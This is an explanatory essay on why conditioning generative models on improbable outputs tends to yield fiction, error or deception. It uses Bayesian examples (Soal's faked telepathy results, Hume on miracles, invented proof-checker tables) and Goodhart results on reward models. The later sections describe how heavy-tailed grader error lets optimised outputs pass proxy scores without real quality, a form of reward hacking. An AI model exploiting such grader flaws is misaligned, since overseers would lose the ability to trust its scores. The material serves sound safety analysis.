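# How generative models meet improbable requests with fiction, error or deception

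## What it means to ask a generative model for an unlikely output

A generative model is a program that learns the statistical patterns in a body of data and produces new examples of the same kind. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, does this with text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) based on the text so far, picks one, and repeats. Most requests are for common kinds of text, such as a polite letter, but some are for text that almost nobody has written, such as a correct proof of a famous open problem. Many documents look like such a proof, but nearly all are mistakes, jokes or frauds. A model that reproduces the patterns of human writing will tend to reproduce that mixture unless something in the request or its training shifts the proportions.

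*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example involving the alignment problem, the unsolved problem of building AI systems that reliably do what people intend. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 continue the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model wrote that there is no single solution and gave general advice about defining a system's goals. The researchers then put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the heading. ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation in the field. This time the model wrote an introduction with the sentence "This report presents a full solution to the AI alignment problem", followed by an outline of what the report would discuss.

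The refusal was a good prediction, because a paper with that title, written today, would more probably discuss what a solution might involve than contain one. ARC's name changed which documents were likely to follow, but it did not produce a solution. The introduction promises "a set of principles and strategies" and includes none of them. Hubinger and colleagues concede that they had obtained a prediction of an article that claims to solve alignment, and that they could not tell whether it was the model's best attempt.

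The example is only an illustration. GPT-3.5 is an early model by present standards, and the evidence consists of two completions, each from a first try. The researchers ran the model at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely next token, so the completions don't show how varied its other answers might have been. OpenAI had also trained this version further on human ratings. An older model without that training seemed to treat the title as similarly implausible, though its output at temperature zero was full of repetition. The researchers had earlier used an example with a future date in place of ARC's name, but dropped it when further trials left them unsure that the effect was real.

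### Probabilities before and after a condition

A model's probability for a text is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each token given the tokens before it. The base distribution is the model's probabilities for all possible outputs before anyone makes a special demand. A condition is a requirement on the output, which a user can impose by prompting, filtering samples, or training. P(C) is the total probability, in the base distribution, of all outputs that meet a condition C.

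Surprisal measures how improbable an event is, in bits. It is the negative base-2 logarithm of the event's probability, so an event with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability 1 in 1,024 has 10 bits, and one with probability 1 in a million has about 20. Each additional bit halves the probability. The scale is convenient because the probabilities in question can be extremely small, and because adding bits corresponds to multiplying probabilities.

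Once an output x is known to meet the condition, its probability becomes

P(x | C) = P(x) / P(C)

and the probability of every output that fails the condition becomes zero. The vertical bar reads "given". Suppose, to take invented figures, that exactly three texts meet some condition. One is a flawed proof with base probability 0.0006, one a parody with 0.0003, and one a sound proof with 0.0001. Together they make P(C) equal to 0.001, a surprisal of just under 10 bits. Dividing by 0.001 gives the flawed proof a probability of 0.6, the parody 0.3 and the sound proof 0.1.

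The sound proof has gained enormously, from one chance in ten thousand to one in ten. But the other two texts have gained by the same factor of a thousand, and the flawed proof is six times as likely as the sound one, exactly as before. This holds for any two outputs x and y that both meet the condition:

P(x | C) / P(y | C) = P(x) / P(y)

In *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the opening chapter of his book *Causality*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl describes the multiplier 1/P(C) as the degree of surprise at learning that C holds. A more surprising condition multiplies the probability of every output that meets it by a larger factor, and that factor is the same for all of them. The odds between the flawed proof and the sound one change only if the flawed proof fails the condition, so a further requirement that removes only the parody leaves them at six to one.

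### Likelihood and merit

Arun Jose (2022) argues in *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* that a generative model asked for a scene with a lot of paperclips will produce one in which somebody goes to a shop and buys a lot of them. A familiar thought experiment in AI safety imagines a machine that has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible and turns all available matter into them. That machine would satisfy the request far more thoroughly than the shopper, but the shopper is far more probable. Conditioning ranks outcomes by how likely they were to begin with, without regard to how well they serve the purpose behind the request.

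In the paperclip case that is reassuring, and Jose presents it as an advantage of generative models over systems that optimise for a goal. He also describes a less reassuring case of his own, using a time-travel device from the novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. A person who can use the device to send notes back in time wants a password, and resolves to alter any note that arrives with a wrong password before sending it back. This plan is meant to leave only one self-consistent history, in which the note carries the right password. But a history in which the note reads "Do not mess with time", and the person sends it back unaltered, is also self-consistent, and it requires a smaller departure from the ordinary course of events.

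Asking for a great scientific result is more like asking for a password than ordering paperclips. The ordinary way of meeting the request is worthless to the person asking. The model's tendency toward likely outcomes, which rules out the runaway machine, also makes the result they want less likely.

### What a condition can test

These odds matter because a user generally cannot condition a model on its text being true. Hubinger and colleagues explain why with an example from earlier work by Paul Christiano and others. A program predicts what a security camera in a vault will record. The camera shows a diamond on its stand, but it would show the same thing if a thief had taken the diamond and put a screen with a picture of it in front of the lens. A user can condition the program on what the camera shows, but not on where the diamond is.

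For a language model, the counterpart of the camera is the whole process by which text is written, published, collected and turned into training data. A prompt can set conditions only on what this process records, and the researchers call such a condition an observation conditional. A user can ask for a text that is presented as a solution, cites the right literature, or comes with the endorsement of five professors. These features help because they are more common among sound papers than among unsound ones, but an unsound paper can have all of them.

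The size of the gap varies with the task. If the request is for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to a given large number, anyone can check the answer by multiplying, and an answer that passes has the quality the asker wanted. No such check exists for an essay on how to solve alignment. Most requests for excellent work fall between these two cases.

To predict well, a model has to weigh the different states of the world that could have led to an observation. Evan Hubinger gives the example of a model that must continue a text in which he moves away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he is going home to his family. If the training data included the fact that he grew up in the Bay Area, the model might infer an earthquake instead. The observation is the same in both cases, but the inferred cause depends on the model's base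 distribution.

### Rival explanations

Here, an explanation is a kind of process that could have produced a text meeting the condition. Five matter most for improbable requests. The author may have understood the problem and solved it (skill), or tried in earnest and made a mistake that the condition does not rule out (error). A guess or an ordinary attempt may have happened to meet the condition (luck), as when a student who has learned nothing ticks the right box. The text may belong to a story, joke or parody in which the solution exists (fiction). Or the author may have known that the text was no solution and written it to pass for one (deceit).

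When skill explains why an output meets the condition, the output normally has the quality the asker wanted. Explanations such as fiction, error or deception don't require that quality, and they are usually far more probable in the base distribution. "Author" here means the sort of writer who would produce such a text. A model that predicts text can produce a parody simply because parodies usually follow a heading like the one it was given.

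These explanations compete. In the standard illustration, from Pearl and Russell's *Bayesian Networks* (2010), wet pavement makes it more likely both that it rained and that the sprinkler was on, but learning that the sprinkler was on makes rain less likely again. This pattern is called explaining away, and Pearl's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* has a section on it. In a similar example from Kevin Murphy's *A Brief Introduction to Graphical Models and Bayesian Networks*, the probability that the sprinkler was on is 0.43 given wet grass, but falls to 0.19 given that it also rained.

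Henrion and Druzdzel (2013) work through a richer example in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*. Harry starts to sneeze while visiting a new acquaintance. He may be getting a cold, which has a prior probability of 0.08, or there may be a cat in the house (prior probability 0.1), which would bring on an allergy with probability 0.8. A cold and an allergy each cause sneezing with probability 0.9, and nothing else does. Paw prints on the furniture could come from a cat, a dog or, occasionally, something else. The probability of a cold changes as follows; the entries for the cat and for the paw prints alone are calculated here from their figures.

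| What Harry has observed | Probability that he has a cold |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.08 |
| Sneezing | 0.52 |
| Sneezing, and the cat itself | 0.11 |
| Sneezing, and paw prints | 0.27 |
| Sneezing, paw prints, and a dog barking | 0.44 |

Once Harry sees the cat, the sneezing is barely evidence of a cold anymore. The barking dog accounts for the paw prints, so the cat becomes less likely and the probability of a cold rises most of the way back to what it was.

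The same reasoning applies to a text that announces a great discovery. If we learn that it came from a humour magazine, fiction explains the announcement, and the chance that the author made the discovery falls back towards its tiny starting value. Evidence against fiction raises that chance, but it also raises the chances of error and deceit, because ruling out one explanation doesn't change the relative odds of the others. In Harry's case there were only two possible explanations, so evidence against an allergy raised only the chance of a cold.

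Henrion and Druzdzel derive the condition for explaining away between two causes that are independent beforehand. The causes compete if the probability of the effect with both present, multiplied by its probability with neither, is less than the product of its probabilities with each cause alone. In Harry's case, the two products are 0.99 times 0 and 0.9 times 0.9. Druzdzel (2013) points out in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes* that the inequality can also go the other way. Smoke suggests a fire, which needs both fuel and a spark, so evidence of fuel makes a spark more likely. Talent and long effort may be related like this in a difficult proof, but skill and fiction are not, because either is enough to produce a text that claims success.

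A filter that accepts either of two unrelated qualities creates the same competition between them. Pearl imagines a graduate school that admits people with either high grades or exceptional musical talent. Even if the two are unrelated in the population, they will be negatively correlated among the students, since a student with poor grades must have got in through music. Similarly, if a marker passes proofs that are either correct or beautifully presented, fine presentation is slight evidence against correctness among the proofs that pass.

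### Prompts as approximate conditions

The formula for P(x | C) assumes a condition on the whole text, but a prompt fixes only the beginning. At ordinary sampling settings, a model continuing a prompt draws from its own distribution over texts that begin with those words. The person asking wants a text that solves the problem, so they have to guess which opening words tend to come before such texts, as with "ARC Technical Report".

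In principle, one can condition exactly on an observable property by drawing texts from the base distribution until one has it. This takes 1/P(C) draws on average, or 2 raised to the power of the surprisal in bits, which is 1,024 draws at 10 bits and about a trillion at 40. People therefore use substitutes, such as keeping the highest-scoring of a fixed number of samples, or training that builds the condition into the model. Even exact conditioning would not change the six-to-one odds between the flawed proof and the sound one.

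Prompts are also a poor way to specify the circumstances in which a text appeared. Hubinger and colleagues note that a user may want to condition on an article having appeared on the *New York Times* website, but a prompt can only include the newspaper's name, which anyone can type. Training on text labelled with its address and date would help, although a label is also just an observation that someone could fake. Models also use such cues inconsistently. When the researchers had an earlier version of GPT-3.5 judge whether newspaper excerpts were authentic, it accepted a report of Democratic success in the midterm elections dated to a year without midterms, and a report of snow in New York dated July.

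Researchers hypothesize that a language model is a predictor that conditions on observations. Hubinger and colleagues list several alternatives, including that the model is a loose collection of rules of thumb. They think the predictor hypothesis is plausible for current models, but they are least sure of it for models trained on human ratings, such as GPT-3.5, which they use as an example.

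## How the probabilities of rival explanations are compared

Two texts that both meet a condition keep the same odds relative to each other, but the odds between two explanations can change. Each explanation covers many texts, and the condition may be met by a large share of one explanation's texts and hardly any of the other's. For example, most sound proofs would pass an expert's review and almost no parodies would, so requiring a text to pass raises the odds of a sound proof relative to a parody.

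### Posterior odds and the crossover point

Let P(A) be the probability that explanation A produced a text, before anyone imposes a condition, and let P(C | A) be the chance that a text from A meets condition C. Multiplying the two gives the probability that A produced the text and the text meets C. Dividing by P(C) gives P(A | C), the probability of A once we know that the condition holds. The same steps work for a rival explanation B. When we divide one result by the other, P(C) cancels, which leaves

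P(A | C) / P(B | C) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(C | A) / P(C | B)]

The left-hand side is the posterior odds. The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, and the second is the Bayes factor, which is how many times as often A's texts meet the condition as B's do. If flawed proofs outnumber sound ones by 8,000 to 1, and a sound proof is 80 times as likely to pass some test, then among the proofs that pass, flawed ones still outnumber sound ones by 100 to 1.

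A reader with a single text can use the posterior odds to judge where it probably came from. When a generative model's samples go through a filter, the same odds give the ratio of flawed to sound proofs among those that pass.

Rival explanations are easy to compare in bits. Each explanation's total is its own surprisal plus the surprisal of meeting the condition given that explanation. The explanation with the smallest total is the most probable, and each bit by which its total is below a rival's doubles its odds against that rival.

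An explanation with a lower prior probability than its rival can therefore become the more probable of the two if its texts meet the condition more often. The crossover point is the degree of improbability of the condition at which the Bayes factor in favour of that explanation equals the prior odds against it.

The statistician I. J. Good measured how strongly people believe things by finding the crossover point, where the evidence would make them think a claim as likely to be true as false. The physicist E. T. Jaynes describes the method in *Queer uses for probability theory* (2003), a chapter of his textbook on probability. Suppose Mr Smith claims he can always tell which number from 0 to 9 you have written down. Most people feel sure that he can't, but they could not say whether the probability that he can is one in a million or one in a trillion. They can estimate it by imagining an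 experiment and asking how many correct guesses would bring them to the crossover point. Someone who guesses blindly is right one time in ten, and someone with the power is right every time, so each correct guess multiplies the odds in Smith's favour by ten. A person who would reach the crossover point after ten correct guesses must have started at odds of about one to ten billion, or 33 bits, which was Jaynes's own figure for extrasensory perception (ESP).

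### Mrs Stewart's card guesses

Good's method assumes that ESP and chance are the only possibilities. In *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of the same chapter, Jaynes considers a real report that could have other explanations. In the 1940s Samuel Soal, a mathematics lecturer in London, had tested Gloria Stewart for telepathy. With five possible cards, she had a one in five chance of guessing each one correctly. In 37,100 trials, chance alone would give about 7,420 correct guesses, with a standard deviation of 77. Soal and his colleague Frederick Bateman reported 9,410. That is only 25.4% instead of 20%, but nearly 26 standard deviations above the expected number.

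Jaynes first compares two hypotheses: that Stewart was guessing, and that she had enough telepathic ability to be right 25.36% of the time. With that ability, she would get exactly 9,410 with a probability of about 1 in 200, which is unremarkable, since any exact total is fairly unlikely. The Bayes factor in favour of telepathy is e raised to the power nH, where n is the number of trials and

H = f ln(f/p) + (1 − f) ln((1 − f)/(1 − p))

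Here f is the observed success rate, p is the rate expected by chance, and ln is the natural logarithm. H is about 0.00846, so nH is about 314, and the Bayes factor is roughly 10 to the power of 136. (The usual bell-curve approximation exaggerates this factor by more than eight orders of magnitude, so it is unreliable for events this improbable.) Jaynes's prior odds of one to ten billion make no practical difference against a Bayes factor this large. If these were the only two hypotheses, he would have had to accept that Stewart was telepathic.

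Jaynes then adds a third hypothesis, which he calls deception, though it also covers error. It includes innocent mistakes in the records, Stewart amusing herself with a hidden mirror, researchers leaving out her bad days, and someone inventing the whole thing. Any of these could produce 9,410 correct guesses about as easily as real telepathy could. The Bayes factor between deception and telepathy is therefore about 1, so their posterior odds are about the same as their prior odds. Jaynes gave each of these explanations a higher prior probability than telepathy.

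The table below compares the three hypotheses as the number of guesses grows and the success rate stays at 25.4%. It uses Jaynes's prior for telepathy and an invented prior of 1 in 1,000 for deception. At this rate, about 82 guesses provide one bit of evidence against chance.

| Number of guesses | Chance | Deception | Telepathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 820 | 49% | 51% | 1 in 20 million |
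| 2,700 | 1 in 8 million | over 99.9999% | 1 in 10 million |
| 37,100 | effectively 0 | over 99.9999% | 1 in 10 million |

Deception becomes more probable than chance after about 820 guesses. Telepathy becomes as probable as chance only after about 2,700, and by then deception is ten million times as probable as either. The results raise the probability of telepathy by a factor of a thousand overall, but never above 1 in 10 million, however long the experiment goes on. Extra guesses only take probability away from chance, and nearly all of it goes to deception. The enthusiasts' evidence therefore had the opposite effect to the one they intended, because a score that was harder to explain by luck was stronger evidence of a mistake or a trick.

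Jaynes concedes that his calculation is still naive because it treats the guesses as independent. After a few hundred trials with too many hits, anyone would suspect some systematic cause and expect the excess to continue. He thinks allowing for this would change the figures but not the general conclusion.

The choice of chance model matters too. Mayo's blog post *Statistics and ESP research (Diaconis)*, which quotes a 1978 paper by the statistician and magician Persi Diaconis, gives an example that involves no trickery. Radio listeners posted in their guesses at a random sequence of cards, and far more were right than would be expected from random guessing. But people favour certain sequences when they guess, and Diaconis says that a better analysis gives no cause for surprise.

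### What would have changed the conclusion

On evidence of this kind, telepathy would be the most probable explanation only if its prior probability were greater than that of all the deception hypotheses together. Ruling out one or two of them is not nearly enough. If the 1 in 1,000 for deception is spread evenly over a hundred possible mechanisms and an investigator eliminates ninety-nine, the last one still has a prior of 1 in 100,000, which is 100,000 times that of telepathy.

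The alternative is to find evidence that a deceiver could not easily produce, as Jaynes had to do. He and G. L. Bretthorst developed a method for analysing signals such as those from nuclear magnetic resonance, a technique for studying molecules. Their method improved the resolution by orders of magnitude. He believed that other researchers would have accepted a claimed improvement of 50% at once, but they found it easier to believe that the two of them were charlatans than that any method could be so good. So Jaynes and Bretthorst gave away their computer programs, which doubters could run on any data they liked. A worthless method would almost certainly have failed that test, so fraud could no longer account for the results, even though such a good method was as surprising as ever.

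Educated people in the eighteenth century wrongly dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky, until French scientists studied the fragments of a fall at Laigle in 1803. The sceptics' reasoning had the same structure as Jaynes's, and he accepts the implication that people who reason perfectly well can disbelieve someone who is telling the truth.

In Stewart's case the sceptics were right to suspect deception, and the culprit was apparently Soal. The first strong evidence came from his earlier experiments with another subject, Basil Shackleton. According to *S.G. Soal* (Scott, 1988), these had seemed exceptionally rigorous, with many witnesses and handwritten copies of the score sheets posted to a philosopher in Cambridge after each session. In 1973 Scott and P. Haskell found statistical evidence that someone had changed ones into fours and fives in three of the forty sessions, turning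 misses into hits. A participant had reported seeing Soal do this. In 1978 B. Markwick found that the lists of target cards reused long runs of digits from earlier sessions, with occasional extra digits inserted that were nearly always hits.

West and Markwick published a similar investigation of the Stewart records in 2018. According to Psi Encyclopedia's *Samuel George Soal*, most of the surviving score sheets turned out to be altered copies, some with crude imitations of the witnesses' signatures. When Bateman was shown a copy bearing his signature, he said it was a forgery. According to the encyclopedia, Stewart was a victim of Soal's manipulation, and it is impossible to tell whether any of the scores were genuine.

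One case of fraud isn't enough to judge whether Jaynes chose sensible priors, but it illustrates how a safeguard can look impressive without doing much to distinguish between rival explanations. Signed sheets are good evidence that an experimenter wasn't careless, but much weaker evidence that he wasn't dishonest, because a dishonest experimenter can sign them himself.

Mayo objects to assigning priors to hypotheses like ESP at all. She argues that researchers know specific flaws in ESP experiments and ways to prevent them, and that a degree of belief in ESP doesn't capture this knowledge. If researchers suspect that a psychic is switching the film in a camera, she says, they should keep him away from the film and see what happens. One of her readers replies that Jaynes's approach does account for the flaws, because it gives each one its own probability. Her advice also fits the formula,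 since keeping the psychic away from the film lowers the chance that trickery produces a good picture. But she is right to ask whose priors we should use. The calculation can't supply them, and when they are guesses, the result is partly a guess.

### Hume's rule for miracles

David Hume reached a similar conclusion in the eighteenth century, without any mathematics. In *Of Miracles*, he wrote that if someone claims to have seen a dead man come back to life, we should ask whether it is more likely that this happened or that the person is lying or mistaken, and "always reject the greater miracle". He held that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be even more miraculous.

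The entry on miracles in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how to derive a version of this rule from the formula for posterior odds. Let M be the claim that the miracle happened and E the testimony. The odds on M are

P(M | E) / P(not M | E) = [P(M) / P(not M)] × [P(E | M) / P(E | not M)]

A miracle is extremely improbable, so P(not M) is close to 1. If we also assume that the witness would certainly have reported a real miracle, P(E | M) is 1. The odds in favour of the miracle are then about P(M) / P(E | not M), so it is more likely than not only if its prior probability is greater than the chance of getting this testimony without it. If the prior probability is one in a million, and there is one chance in a thousand that we would hear the story even if it were false, the odds are about a thousand to one against the miracle.

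Philosophers disagree about whether Hume meant this. Peter Millican thinks Hume was concerned with how often a whole type of testimony is false, whereas P(E | not M) is about one particular piece of testimony. The difference matters because a typical announcement of a great proof is almost worthless as evidence, but a particular one may include details that almost no false announcement would have.

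A more serious objection is that the rule still allows testimony to establish a miracle, although people often take Hume to have shown that no testimony could ever be enough. Charles Babbage, the designer of early mechanical computers, pointed out in 1837 that the weight of testimony multiplies with each independent witness. If each witness is ten times as likely to report the miracle if it happened as if it didn't, six witnesses raise odds of one to a million to even odds, and nine raise them to a thousand to one in favour. With enough such witnesses, any nonzero prior can be overcome. Earman, in *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles*, likewise finds that Bayesian methods clarify Hume's argument but don't support the claim that testimony can never establish a miracle.

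Babbage's argument depends on the witnesses being independent. The philosopher Arif Ahmed replied in 2015 that they plausibly never are, even if they haven't colluded. According to the encyclopedia, he then concedes much of the point, because dependent witnesses can still overcome any prior as long as the information each new one adds doesn't shrink too quickly. For a difficult proof, endorsements from five professors may therefore provide much less than five times as many bits of evidence as one endorsement. If all five were fooled by the same elegant but mistaken step, the last four endorsements add very little.

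### An invented example with four explanations

The example below applies the same method to documents that claim to prove a famous open conjecture. All the figures are invented. The first column gives the share of documents that each explanation accounts for, and the other columns give the chance that a document of that kind meets each of three conditions.

| Explanation | Prior | Convinces a careful layman | Passes expert referees | Passes a proof checker |
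|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | 0.7989 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 |
| Parody | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Deliberate fake | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Genuine proof | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. In this example, a genuine proof passes only half the time because its author may fail to translate it into that language. A fake might occasionally pass by exploiting a bug or by proving a slightly different statement from the famous one.

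Of ten million such documents, 7,989,000 are honest errors, two million are parodies, 10,000 are fakes and 1,000 are genuine. The layman accepts 798,900 of the errors, 2,000 of the parodies, 9,000 of the fakes and 900 of the genuine proofs. He accepts 90% of the genuine proofs and rejects about 92% of the other documents, but 98.5% of the documents he accepts are honest errors.

In this example, the referees let through only one in 10,000 honest errors. They still accept about 800 of them, along with 1,000 fakes and 900 genuine proofs, so a document that passes has a one in three chance of being genuine and is slightly more likely to be fake than genuine. The checker accepts about 500 genuine proofs, 10 fakes and, on average, less than one error.

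Suppose the problem is much harder, so that only one document in 100 million contains a genuine proof, and the share containing honest errors rises slightly to make up the difference. The checker is as reliable as before and still accepts about 10 fakes in every 10 million documents, but it now accepts only one genuine proof in every 200 million, on average. The table gives the results and the surprisal of each condition.

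| Condition | Error | Parody | Fake | Genuine | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful layman | 98.5% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 3.6 bits |
| Expert referees | 30% | 0% | 37% | 33% | 11.9 bits |
| Proof checker | 0.2% | 0% | 2% | 98% | 14.3 bits |
| Proof checker, harder problem | 7% | 0% | 92% | 0.5% | 19.8 bits |

### The two sources of improbability

The condition becomes harder to meet with each row of the table, but the genuine proof's share rises to 98% and then falls sharply. A document may be unlikely to meet a condition for two reasons, and they have opposite effects.

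First, the achievement itself is rare. Moving to the harder problem raised the total for the genuine explanation by 13.3 bits, from 14.3 to 27.6, and left the others practically unchanged, at 19.9 for the fake and 23.6 for honest error. A rarer achievement favours a fake or an honest error as the explanation, because a fake proof of a harder theorem need not be any harder to write.

The second is that the test is strict. Replacing the referees with the checker added 10 bits to the total for honest error and 6.6 to the total for a fake, but less than one to the total for a genuine proof. A strict test favours the genuine explanation if it is much harder to pass without the quality the asker wants than with it. A test that rejects genuine and worthless documents at the same rate leaves the odds between them unchanged, however many it rejects.

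Suppose we return to the easier problem and the layman, but also require the document's serial number, written in binary, to end in a particular string of eleven digits. Only one document in 2,048 will satisfy this, so the surprisal of the combined condition rises to 14.6 bits, slightly more than the 14.3 bits for passing the proof checker. But sound proofs are no more likely than flawed ones to have the right serial number, so honest errors still make up 98.5% of the documents that pass. By contrast, 98% of the documents that pass the checker are genuine proofs.

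The same distinction matters for witnesses. McGrew (2025) points out in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* that a report isn't less credible when its content is improbable merely because it is specific. Suppose a witness who is right nine times out of ten says that ticket 79 won a lottery with a million tickets. The prior probability was one in a million, but a mistaken witness would also have had only about one chance in a million of naming that ticket. These two small probabilities cancel, and the report is 90% likely to be true. Now suppose she sees one ball drawn from an urn with 999 black balls and one white one, and says it was white. She gets the colour wrong one time in ten, and every mistake about a black ball produces this same report, so the chance that the ball was white is only 1 in 112. Yet her lottery report had the higher surprisal, at 20 bits compared with 3.3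 for her report about the urn.

The exact wording of almost any long text that a model writes is extremely improbable, but this has no bearing on whether the text's argument is sound. Total surprisal doesn't determine which explanation is most probable, so anyone who sets a demanding condition needs to compare how improbable it is that the condition would be met under each explanation.

On the harder problem, a genuine proof would become more likely than a fake only if the checker let through fewer than one fake in 200,000, instead of one in 1,000. This assumes that better checking reduces the number of fakes that pass. It would not do so against a hostile author who could meet any condition we set, and the prior odds alone would then determine which explanation was more likely.

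## What happens as a required score is raised: skill, error and luck

The referees and the proof checker in the last example either accepted a document or rejected it. Many graders give a score instead, so the person asking can make the condition as demanding as they like by raising the required score. Whether a higher required score selects better work depends on the grader's mistakes and, where chance affects the results, on luck.

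The simplest model of a proxy score (a measurable stand-in for quality, such as a grader's mark) treats it as a sum:

U = V + X

Here U is the score, V is the true quality of the text, and X is the grader's error. We assume for now that V and X are independent, meaning that the grader's error is unrelated to how good the text is.

### When quality and error are both normal

Suppose that V and X both follow normal distributions (bell curves) with an average of zero, and that their standard deviations are a and b. Let k stand for a²/(a² + b²). The covariance of V with U is a², and the variance of U is a² + b², so the quantity V − kU has zero covariance with U. For variables that are jointly normal, zero covariance implies independence. Learning the score therefore tells us nothing about V − kU, whose average stays at zero, and so

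E[V | U = u] = ku

where E[V | U = u] is the average quality of texts that score u. On average, quality accounts for a constant share k of any score, however high, and error for the rest.

If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and error a standard deviation of 2, k is 1/5. Texts that score 10 have an average quality of 2, and the grader's error accounts for the other 8 points on average. Only about one text in 258,000 scores 10 or more, which is 18 bits, while one in 44 has a quality of at least 2. With a perfect grader, the same 18 bits would give a quality of about 4.5. This grader wastes most of the asker's effort, but raising the required score still helps, since texts that score 20 have an average quality of 4.

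When errors are normally distributed, pushing hard on an imperfect measure does not defeat its purpose. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Thomas and Kwa (2023) describe this case as an objection to a common reading of Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. On that reading, pushing hard enough on any imperfect measure defeats its purpose. But Thomas and Kwa also warn that the normal distribution is a misleading default, because extreme values are much rarer in it than in most real data.

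### Heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the probability that the variable exceeds some large value x. A normal tail shrinks faster and faster. If a normal variable is at least 4 standard deviations above its average, the chance that it is at least 5 above is under 1%, so raising the threshold from 4 to 5 adds almost 7 bits. A heavy tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. If the chance of exceeding x is 1/x², for example, raising x from 100 to 101 adds only 0.03 bits.

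The most likely way to reach a high score depends on how quality and error are distributed. If both are normal, each further point of either one lowers the probability by a larger factor than the last, so a high score usually combines some of each. With heavy tails, further points reduce the probability only slightly once a value is already large, so one of the two is more likely to supply nearly all of the score. If quality and error have the same heavy tail, an extremely high score is equally likely to be almost all quality or almost all error.

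Suppose, with invented figures, that a grader scores 999 texts in 1,000 exactly right and overestimates the other one. The chance that the overestimate exceeds x points is 1/x², for any x of at least 1. Quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the results.

| Score required | Surprisal | Share of passing texts that the grader overestimated | Average quality of passing texts |
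|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.4 bits | 2% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 9.4 bits | 11% | 3.0 |
| 4 | 13.1 bits | 72% | 1.7 |
| 5 | 14.4 bits | 99% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 16.6 bits | nearly 100% | 0.2 |

Raising the required score improves the average quality of the texts that pass, up to a score of about 3. Between 3 and 4, grader error overtakes good work as the most likely reason a text passes. Above that, the average quality falls back towards zero, the average for texts picked at random. A grader that is right 99.9% of the time is therefore useless for finding a text of quality 10, though it is excellent for ordinary purposes.

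Thomas and Kwa proved that quality always falls back in this way under certain conditions. The full proof is in their appendix, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), and in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024). Besides independence, they assume that quality has a finite average and that the error is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than having a heavy tail. It means that when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them is almost certainly responsible. They also assume that the tail of quality is lighter than the tail of error by a factor that grows somewhat faster than the bar t. Then, as t rises, E[V | V + X ≥ t] approaches E[V], the average quality with no bar.

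A text of quality v passes only if the error is at least t − v. Imposing the bar therefore multiplies the probability of each quality v by the chance of an error that large. The proof divides the possible qualities into four ranges, using a margin h that grows much more slowly than t.

For texts with quality between −h and h, the tail of the error is so flat that all have nearly the same chance of passing, so selection hardly changes the distribution of quality in this range. Few texts have quality below −h, and they need an even larger error to pass. Texts between h and t − h need both high quality and a large error, which is much less likely than one enormous error. Texts above t − h need little help from error, but because quality has a lighter tail, they are far rarer than errors large enough to reach the required score. Nearly all passing texts therefore have quality between −h and h,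 distributed much as it was before selection.

The opposite result holds if the tail of the error falls faster than any exponential, as a normal tail does, and quality has no upper limit. For any quality c, a text worse than c passes only if its error exceeds t − c, while a text better than c + 1 passes whenever its error exceeds t − c − 1. As t rises, errors above t − c become vanishingly rare compared with errors above t − c − 1, so almost none of the passing texts are worse than c. This is true for every c, so the average quality of the passing texts rises without limit.

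If quality has the heavier tail, the first theorem applies with quality and error swapped. As the required score rises, the average error of the passing texts returns to its ordinary level, and quality accounts for the rest of the score. In a field where a few works are enormously better than everything else, even a grader with heavy-tailed errors can find them by setting an extremely high bar. Thomas and Kwa say that nobody knows whether AI alignment research is such a field, so they recommend graders with light-tailed errors to be safe.

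### Errors that depend on quality

If the grader's errors are independent of a text's quality, a better text is always at least as likely to pass, so selecting for a high score is never worse than choosing at random. This is no longer guaranteed if the errors depend on quality. The appendix gives an example in which the grader is right on average about texts of every quality, yet the average quality of the passing texts falls without limit as the required score rises. This happens because the errors vary most on the worst texts, so those texts get the highest scores.

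Kwa and colleagues give a milder example with normally distributed quality and light-tailed errors. The grader is perfectly accurate about very good and very bad texts, but makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on texts whose quality is between −1 and 1. At a high enough bar, nearly all the passing texts come from this middling range. Their average quality approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because the texts at the top of the range need the smallest errors to pass. With either limit, raising the bar eventually stops yielding better texts, whereas light-tailed errors that were independent of quality would have guaranteed steady improvement.

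A forum reader who reviewed *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* thought independence was implausible in most cases of interest. People usually choose a measure because it works in ordinary circumstances, but it may be unrelated to quality elsewhere. Smiles on human-looking faces normally indicate happy people, but they wouldn't in a world with more dummies than humans. Thomas and Kwa themselves expect more elaborate plans to vary more in quality and be harder to grade. They mention formal proofs as a case where really good work may be easier to check.

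### Measured tails of reward models

Developers often grade a language model's outputs with a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people would prefer. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a small one from the OpenAssistant project and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. Both scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 short texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat.

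The scores of the Llama texts were approximately normally distributed, as were the small model's scores of random tokens. Starling's scores of random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. Random samples rarely include the most extreme cases, so the researchers also searched automatically for token sequences with unusually high scores. They found some, but Llama was so unlikely to produce them that making it do so even 1% of the time would have required a large change to the model and raised the average score by less than 0.03 points.

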